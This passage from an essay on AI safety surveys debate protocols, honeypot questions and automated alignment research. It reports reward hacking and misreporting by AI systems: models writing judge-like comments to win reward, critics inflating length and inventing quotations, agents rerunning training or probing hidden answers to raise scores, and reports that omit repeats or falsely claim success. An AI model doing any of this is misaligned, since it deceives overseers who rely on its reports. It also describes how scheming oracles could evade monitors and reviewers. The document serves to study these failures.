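If one of ten claims is false and neither side can tell which, the estimator gives each a probability of 90 per cent. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which 90 per cent is only ten points too low. After another split of the same kind, the error is about one point. The prover earns very little from an argument with a hidden flaw, because it can't find the flaw either.

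The proof shows that an honest estimator can avoid losing, on average, to a dishonest prover while using little more computation than the prover. It also shows that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if its argument is stable. An argument has stability *ρ* if giving each smaller claim a chance *ε* of being wrong makes the conclusion wrong with a probability of at most *ρε*. If a conclusion needs support from a majority of studies and two thirds support it, *ρ* is 4. If it needs all of ten steps to be right, *ρ* is 10. A July 2026 correction replaced a faulty definition of stability in the first version of the proof. Because the method requires stability, it rejects some correct arguments. It also works only when arguments are split into a few claims at a time, because the proof's limit on the estimator's computation grows at least eightfold with each extra claim.

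*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer, simpler method with stronger guarantees. The first debater splits its claim into parts and says which are true. The second either wins by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, or picks one part to examine further. Under these rules, honesty is the best strategy for both sides on every question, whatever the other side does. The second debater catches a lie with a probability of at least 1/*ρ* in each round. With *ρ* = 4 and three rounds, this comes to 1 in 64, so catching a lie 99 per cent of the time takes about 290 repeats.

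That greatly reduces the work for a majority of 99 studies, where checking everything through three levels would mean checking 99³, or nearly a million, small claims. But for a chain of steps that must all be right, *ρ* equals the number of steps, and debate doesn't reduce the work. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do substantially better if it uses people only to answer small questions.

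All of these theorems treat the judge as a fixed source of correct answers. They have no separate standard of truth for the smallest questions, so whatever the judge says about them counts as true. If people share a mistaken belief, a perfect debate will correctly derive conclusions from it. The theorems also assume that the judge's answers don't change because one debater sounds more confident.

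### Debates with real judges

Early experiments on debate had mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews them. Short debates about a text failed to make judges more accurate. Debate did help when only the debaters could see the text, though some of the benefit may come just from hearing quotations. When the judge could see everything, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

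Carro and her co-authors tested debate on ten little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns each, with up to 100 words per turn. The researchers chose human judges so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When a single AI system argued for one answer, accuracy did not improve (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after).

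The improvement is encouraging, but the judges were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten, when random guessing between two statements would be wrong in five. Combining several judges' votes, with weights, raised accuracy to 65.3 per cent. AI judges improved less reliably. Without any planted beliefs, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, although that fall could be due to chance.

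Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether a debater can win on style. They took detective stories with known culprits and had AI systems accuse either the culprit or an innocent suspect. In most debates, they rewrote one side's speeches with jargon, extra length, logical fallacies or an early framing of the case. Each of 369 people judged one debate. The tricks moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers kept only tricks that had changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so the average trick would probably do less, but an oracle trained to win debates would also keep only the tricks that work.

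There is now some evidence about when a critic helps an AI judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) paired strong debaters with weaker judges on programming and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of the five pairings, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers, with the rate of such errors falling by 7 to 10 percentage points. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without checking it. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings aren't many, but a company can check both conditions before it relies on a critic.

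### When training pushes against the judge

Those experiments did not train the debaters. An oracle that gets its reward from a judge has thousands of chances to learn the judge's weaknesses, so results from training are more relevant. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Flash Lite as its judge. They used the known correct answers only to measure progress.

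Without a critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The model learned to write comments in its solutions as though it were the judge. About 90 per cent of its answers contained these comments by the time training was 30 per cent complete. The judge's own reports shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which received whatever reward the solver failed to get. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without the critic and 77.3 for a model trained on the right answers. It then stayed near its peak, which matters more than two extra points of accuracy to a company that can't measure accuracy and so doesn't know when to stop training.

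The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, and they think that debate training without such restrictions leads to hacking the judge by default. Even with a limit, critics facing a deliberately weakened judge invented quotations and accused the solver of misreading the problem. Letting the solver reply made the weakened judge more accurate. This does not necessarily conflict with Elasky and his co-authors' finding about extra rounds, because they studied only models that were not being trained on the debates.

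A short word limit also makes a subtle error harder to explain. In mathematics, 150 words may be enough to point to a bad step, but they are less likely to be enough to explain a flaw in the design of a long experiment. Kenton and colleagues say the most important open question concerns fields without clear right answers, where they expect that judges may find it harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive nonsense.

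### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Another approach is to train the oracle to write answers that are easy to check. In a prover-verifier game, a small model called the verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones. A larger model, the prover, gets a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on school mathematics. They also trained the prover to play a "sneaky" role, writing wrong solutions that the verifier would accept, and used these to make the next verifier harder to fool. Over several rounds, people working under time pressure got better at checking the honest solutions but worse at catching the sneaky ones.

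The method therefore depends on knowing which role the model is playing, which the researchers knew during training because they had the right answers. Elasky and colleagues describe such games as optimising for readable reasoning rather than true conclusions. Readable answers make an honest oracle easier to understand, but a clear style can also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Requiring a tidy layout alone doesn't work either. In a version without a critic, Kenton and his co-authors told their model to write its solutions in short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower than in the ordinary version and then fell quickly. They suspect the model put effort into the format that would otherwise have gone into the mathematics.

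### Mixing in questions with known answers

The company can also mix in questions whose answers it already knows, and reward the oracle on those only for answering truthfully. If the oracle can't tell which questions these are, it risks losing the reward every time it gives a convincing but false answer.

Suppose that on ordinary questions an honest answer earns an average reward of 0.6 and a convincing false one earns 0.9. On a known question, the right answer earns 1 and a false one earns 0. If *s* is the share of known questions, honesty pays better when

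0.6(1 − *s*) + *s* > 0.9(1 − *s*),

which means that *s* must be above 23 per cent. If a false answer to a known question instead costs 9 points, about 3 per cent is enough.

This method works only if the oracle cannot tell the known questions from the others. If it can recognise half of them, it can answer those honestly and lie elsewhere, and the share of known questions in the first example has to rise from 23 to 38 per cent. If it recognises all of them, no share is large enough. The models that singled out 2 per cent of users show that a model can be trained to make this kind of distinction. Textbook problems would be easy to spot. It would be better to use experiments that the company has finished but not published, and sound arguments into which a researcher has inserted one error. However, inserted errors may be cruder than the ones an oracle would make, and a company has a limited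 number of unpublished results.

Kenton and his co-authors also tried training a critic on known answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately as right or wrong when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was hard to sway or inconsistent. So a system may be able to recognise the truth well before it can get a weaker judge to accept it. The company could give its human judges the critic's argument along with the classifier's verdict and the classifier's error rate on questions with known answers.

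The company can also test the judges with questions whose answers are already known. If the judges accept 40 out of 100 arguments with an inserted error, the company learns roughly how reliable their approval is.

### Raters with no stake in the answer

People who ask a question often hope for a particular answer, and if they also set the reward, the oracle can earn it by guessing what they want to hear. Shapira and his co-authors conjecture that RLHF produces more sycophancy when people rate the answers to their own questions, because people with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer answers that share it.

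The comparison data from Meta are only partly consistent with this. Of the three groups of raters, users of the public website, who rated answers to their own questions, showed by far the strongest preference for agreement with mistaken moral claims. But across all claims, crowdworkers who only imagined being the user preferred agreement slightly more than the website's users did. The groups also saw different answers and had different instructions, so the data can't isolate the effect of having asked the question. An experiment that gave the same answers to askers and to independent raters would be a better test.

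Separating the rater from the asker is easy enough to adopt without waiting for that experiment. The rater needs the question and the answer but not the asker's opinion, and the asker's later satisfaction should never affect the reward. Keeping the asker's identity from the oracle also helps. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and his co-authors found that putting a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points.

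An independent rater can still be wrong, and a system that no longer flatters the asker can learn to flatter the rater instead. The overseer who approves each step in MONA can also be wrong or be flattered. Rotating raters makes it harder for the oracle to learn one person's tastes, but it can still learn the mistakes most raters share.

### A claim that nobody can test for years

Suppose the oracle tells the AI company that a training method which keeps today's models honest will also work on a model two generations ahead. Nobody can test this claim until that model exists, and by then the company will have decided whether to use the method.

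The company first has someone write the question without revealing which answer the managers hope for. The oracle then answers and splits its answer into two smaller claims. The first is that most of the company's 30 relevant experiments support the method. The second is that whatever makes the method work in small models will still be present in much larger ones.

Judges can settle the first claim without rereading everything. If the oracle reports that 20 of the 30 experiments support the method, but no more than half actually do, it must have misreported at least 5 of the 20. A critic that picks ten of the 20 at random has a more than 98 per cent chance of including a misreported one. A judge only has to compare the oracle's summary of each chosen experiment with the laboratory's records. If the oracle had reported only 16 supporting experiments, a single misreport could account for the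 majority, so the critic would have to check all 16.

Unlike the first claim, the second has no record that a judge can look up. A critic can say what might change as models grow, and the oracle can reply, but the judge would be choosing between two plausible accounts. Jargon and confidence are likely to sway the judge most in cases like this. The company should let judges answer "not settled" and reward neither side when they do. Otherwise it will train both systems to win arguments that nobody can judge.

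Throughout, the critiques have a word limit, the judges work independently before they vote, and some of the claims they see have known answers. Suppose those show that the judges accept 80 per cent of sound claims and 40 per cent of unsound ones, and that about 30 per cent of the oracle's claims of this kind are sound. The chance that an accepted claim is sound is then

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46 per cent.

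If a good critic reduces the second error rate from 40 to 30 per cent, about the largest improvement Elasky and his co-authors saw, the figure rises to 53 per cent. To reach 95 per cent, the judges would have to accept fewer than one unsound claim in fifty. No experiment with human judges has come near that, and the known claims are probably easier to judge than the real ones. At these error rates, the company can use the judges' approval to choose which of the oracle's claims to test next, but not to decide how to train the stronger model.

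## Asking a confined system for alignment research

The AI company most wants help with alignment research, the work its judges are least able to evaluate. Proponents of oracles still suggest this use most often. A box protects people only temporarily, because someone will eventually want a powerful system that can act in the world. If the oracle worked out how to align that later system, people would no longer have to rely on the box.

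The work also suits an answer channel because it consists mostly of arguments, code and plans for experiments, which a system can deliver in writing. A company can put the computers for many alignment experiments inside the box, whereas drug research needs a laboratory. Copies of a model are also easier to get than researchers. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them, and that thousands of copies could in principle do months of human research in hours.

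### From superalignment to the research intern

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company gave the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by that date, and four years to work out how to align superintelligence. The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability, then run it on a huge scale. It would test whether the automated researcher could be trusted by searching automatically for bad behaviour, and by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its checks caught them.

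Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved the team, but the idea spread. Leike joined Anthropic and is one of Wen's co-authors. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, partly because such a system could also do alignment research, though it adds that this doesn't make rapid self-improvement desirable.

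These systems are agents that run their own experiments, so they are less confined than an oracle. But as with an oracle's answers, people have difficulty knowing when to believe their results.

### Wrong without any scheming

A system with hidden goals might sabotage the alignment research it is asked to do. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automating this research could fail disastrously even without sabotage. They work at Britain's AI Security Institute and include Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate.

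In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI helps to produce a safety assessment of the next. The assessment estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming, or pursuing a hidden goal. If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the model. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned that an assessment could be convincing but wrong. If the research instead found no way to align the next model, at least everyone would know.

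They distinguish crisp tasks, which have clear standards of success, from fuzzy ones, where experts may reasonably disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. Nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture show a bus, but people recognise one when they see it. On other fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically wrong, and a safety assessment depends on at least two of these:

- People can't put a model in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they test something else, such as its honesty in a staged situation. Somebody then has to judge what the result says about the real situation.
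- People have to combine many uncertain results into one probability, which requires knowing how far the errors in those results are related.

Scientists in other fields also make bad judgements. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 made them give it up. The delay in correcting that mistake did little harm. If a safety assessment is too optimistic, the company may not discover the mistake until it has already deployed a misaligned model.

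Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in automated research to be harder to spot than those in human research. Training on approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would. An agent might store a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", and the model under test would learn from the name that it was being tested. Eventually, the AI systems' arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

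Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could happen, but they did no experiment comparing errors in automated and human research. They do cite related problems in recent models. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. Such errors are still fairly easy to catch, because someone can run the code.

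### Twenty studies and one assumption

Suppose twenty studies all find that the next model is safe, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all twenty are wrong is 0.1²⁰, or one in a hundred billion billion, but it can be much higher if the errors are related.

Now suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the studies share a false assumption that makes them all wrong. The chance that they are all wrong is then at least 5 per cent, however many more studies of the same kind are added. Adding one study that doesn't depend on the assumption, with the usual 10 per cent error rate, would reduce it to about 0.5 per cent.

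Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that rely on the same theory of how language models behave. Copies of one model are especially likely to produce such papers because they share weights, training data and rewards. Human reviewers share biases too. The connections can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to interfere with its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't do so fails at once.

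The risk accumulates because each generation helps to assess the next. With a 5 per cent chance of a hidden failure at each step, the chance of at least one failure in ten generations is 40 per cent. If the oracle is scheming, its copies can deliberately give answers with the same flaw, so asking twenty of them gives almost no protection.

The amount of research makes errors harder to catch. If a system writes 200 papers a month and 10 contain a serious error, reviewers who have time to check 20 at random will, on average, pick only one of those 10. They could ask an agent to pick the most important papers, but they would have to trust its choice. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies. These would be scored by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. That would save reviewers time, but it rewards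 agreement with the original research, which may be wrong.

They see two ways to train agents for this work. One is to train them on similar tasks that people can grade and hope the skill carries over. The other is to break hard judgements into easier ones, as debate does, but existing methods don't recombine uncertain answers well when their errors are related.

### Nine copies of Claude and one score

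Automated research has done best when success is a single number. Wen and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people, and the strong student for a system that has outgrown them. The score is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

(student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score).

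The best possible score is the student's score when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the best possible score is 80, and the student scores 75, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap.

The task was to predict which of two chat replies people would prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The copies of Claude, which could run experiments and share findings, recovered 0.97 in five days. Together they used 800 hours of agent time, which cost about $18,000. The comparison somewhat favors Claude because the researchers only tuned existing methods, but the difference is very large.

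The result carried over only partly to other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics and made the student worse at coding. One of the methods gave no significant improvement when the researchers tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system. Anthropic describes that method as the most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78, so the method that reached 0.97 may still be untested at that scale.

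The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually right and told the student to ignore the teacher and choose that answer. Others retrained a model from many random starting points and kept the version that happened to score best. Some changed one prediction at a time and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the hidden answers. The researchers disqualified the cheating they found, but admit they had predicted none of it. Testing on harder questions didn't expose the shortcuts in mathematics and coding, because they worked on those questions too.

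Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems aren't nearly as neat. It expects the bottleneck to move from thinking of ideas to evaluating them.

### Ten failures that people could already measure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, took on more practical problems. They chose ten known faults of language models, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to disguised harmful requests, and a small model to repair for each. Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, in rounds like this:

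1. An agent reads a shared survey of the literature and the results so far, then chooses a method.
2. It writes a short paper describing the method, which it can't change after seeing the result.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects it if it uses benchmark data, copies a stronger model or doesn't match the paper.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
5. A separate program scores the trained model on three to five benchmarks and checks that it hasn't become less capable.

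The score rewards improvement on every benchmark. Each benchmark contributes the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closes, and the score is the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60, 60 and 0 per cent of the gaps therefore scores zero, although the ordinary average is 40 per cent.

The agents improved all ten models, including on benchmarks they had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and in nearly all of the longer conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. Most methods adapted published ideas. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

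For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas, covering seven of the faults. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, this isn't a direct comparison. It shows what repeated trial and error can do when a program can score each attempt, but it is only weak evidence of who has the better judgement.

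They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 per cent. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck, and none of the cheating produced a winning method. However, the monitor that approved the code and the one that confirmed the cheating were both Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers. Any trick that this model fails to recognise as cheating would be missing from the count.

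A smaller experiment was closer to the plan of using one generation of models to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8 that had already had some alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65 per cent on a safety audit covering the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent. Sonnet 5 needed impressively few training examples, about 2,400, but it had been working to raise that audit score, and the audit looked only for those faults.

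These results depended on benchmarks that people had chosen and validated. When the agents worked from a single benchmark, their improvements didn't generalise. They would have nothing to work from for a fault that nobody has noticed yet. Faults that appear only after days of work would also be much slower to study than ones that appear after half an hour of training. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that automated alignment may improve more slowly than the capabilities of the models it is meant to align.

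### When a score is not enough

Even when their work is scored, agents do much worse when they have to find something new. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on AI chips to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Epoch compared their results with a technique from a recent human paper that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15 per cent of the paper's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, seemingly by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

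Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well, although their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the result. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The models also described ideas that did very little as important and new, so the researchers had to check every result. The faults in Chen and colleagues' study may have been easier to fix because the small models had plenty of room to improve and the literature already contained good methods.

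Ordinary research work causes problems too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22 per cent of its runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Bowkis and colleagues fear this kind of error, in which an unintentional mistake leads to a convincing conclusion.

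In November, Epoch AI tested six newer models on its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although they score about equally on Epoch's index of benchmarks. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better human work, which is a bad sign for any plan to have copies of a model review each other.

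This is changing quickly. In the same month, by OpenAI's estimate, its agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of tasks that involved writing code for running models. These are tasks in AI research generally, and most have a result that someone can test soon afterwards. The figures therefore suggest that the parts of alignment research that resemble ordinary engineering will get much faster, perhaps well before the judgements that an assessment depends on.

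Agents may be better at checking than at inventing. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a twelve-week study in which 936 agents from 35 laboratories wrote papers and reviewed each other's work. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code, but produced few new ideas. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents openly withdrew or revised a claim before their papers came out. Most of the experiments used small models so that anyone could repeat them, whereas a company often can't repeat an experiment on its largest model.

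In October 2026, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviewed a published safety assessment in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, not because of their alignment training or Anthropic's safeguards. It called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The review shows that a company can reach a conclusion its critics think is probably true without evidence that would support the same conclusion about a more capable model. It doesn't show that automation makes assessments worse.

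### Whether checking is easier than producing

Leike defended automating alignment research in a 2022 essay, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He argued that evaluating work is generally easier than producing it. Spectators can tell who won a match they couldn't have played in, and reviewing a paper is hard but easier than writing one. Wen and colleagues' experience supports him, since they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' methods than they would have spent proposing them.

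Yudkowsky doubts that this holds for alignment. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, he said that most people have great trouble telling whether he or Paul Christiano makes more sense on the subject. If people can't settle a disagreement between two honest humans who are trying to help, he sees little hope that they will recognise a good answer from an AI that might be deceiving them. This is a strong point about the questions those two disagree on, such as how a much more capable system would behave, but it is less relevant to whether a training method reduces sycophancy by 20 per cent.

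John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, makes a similar objection that doesn't require any deception. In a 2022 essay about air-conditioner ratings on Amazon, he discussed portable machines with a single hose, which blow hot air out of the window and so draw warm air into the house through gaps elsewhere. Buyers still rate them highly because the air coming out of the machine is cold. Christiano replied that the loss was smaller than Wentworth claimed, so the buyers might not be making much of a mistake. In later essays, Wentworth argued that people who outsource alignment research without understanding it will get work that looks good to them, and said this worries him more than scheming by early AI systems.

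Checking an answer isn't always easier than producing it. A programmer can easily write a program that is certain to finish and know why it will, but someone who sees only the code may be unable to work out that it will finish. Checking is easy when the producer hands over the reasons in a form the checker can follow, such as a formal proof. The reasons for a forecast about a model that doesn't exist yet can't be given in such a form.

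In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says he thinks there is a real chance of doing so safely, but that it could easily fail. He is more hopeful about empirical work, which people can judge much as they judge other experimental science, than about conceptual work, where they have to rely on arguments. He would automate the empirical work earlier and use its results, for example about how training generalises, to make it safer to automate the rest. That seems the most sensible order, though it doesn't remove Bowkis and colleagues' objection, because somebody still has to make a conceptual judgement about what the experiments show.

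Much of the disagreement comes from treating alignment research as one activity:

| Kind of work | How hard it is to check | Whose argument fits best |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing a known fault | Easier than producing it, if people have several good benchmarks and keep one hidden | Leike's |
| Finding a new fault | Easy once there is an example that others can repeat | Leike's |
| Inventing a better training method | Easier than producing it, but people must repeat the runs and look for copied ideas | Carlsmith's hope for empirical work |
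| Explaining why a method will work on a much stronger model | Perhaps as hard as producing it | Yudkowsky's and Wentworth's |
| Writing an overall safety assessment | Very hard, because related errors may be invisible in each separate study | That of Bowkis and colleagues |

### What the company could ask for

The company should more often ask its oracle how a training method fails than ask for reassurance that it works. Staff can test a claim that the method fails in a certain situation by recreating that situation, but no finite number of tests can prove that it never fails. If the oracle reports no failures, the company shouldn't treat that as evidence of safety, because the oracle may have missed some or chosen not to report them.

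A company can also ask for ways to reduce known faults, using benchmarks that people have fixed beforehand. Part of the setup in Chen and colleagues' study would fit in a box. Cutting off the internet did not detectably lower the agents' score, whereas removing the literature survey lowered it from 29 to 21 per cent, though each result comes from a single run. The company could therefore put a library, some small models and the chips to train them inside the box, and let out only the finished method. But each agent also kept a file of notes from one session to the next, which resets are meant to prevent. The company would have to accept slower work or have a person rewrite the notes between sessions.

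Before using a method, the staff should retrain the model themselves several times, from random starting points that the oracle didn't choose. They should then test it on something the oracle has never received a score for. They should ask for no more work than they can review, because twenty papers checked properly are worth more than 200 skimmed.

People should write the overall safety assessment, including a list of the assumptions that several studies share. For each assumption, they can commission a study that doesn't depend on it, preferably from people or from an unrelated model. They can also ask the oracle for assumptions they have missed, which is again a request to find faults.

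The company can also test its reviewers on whole bodies of research, as well as on single arguments with an inserted error. Bowkis and colleagues suggest having one team use an AI to hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team, also assisted by AI, try to find them.
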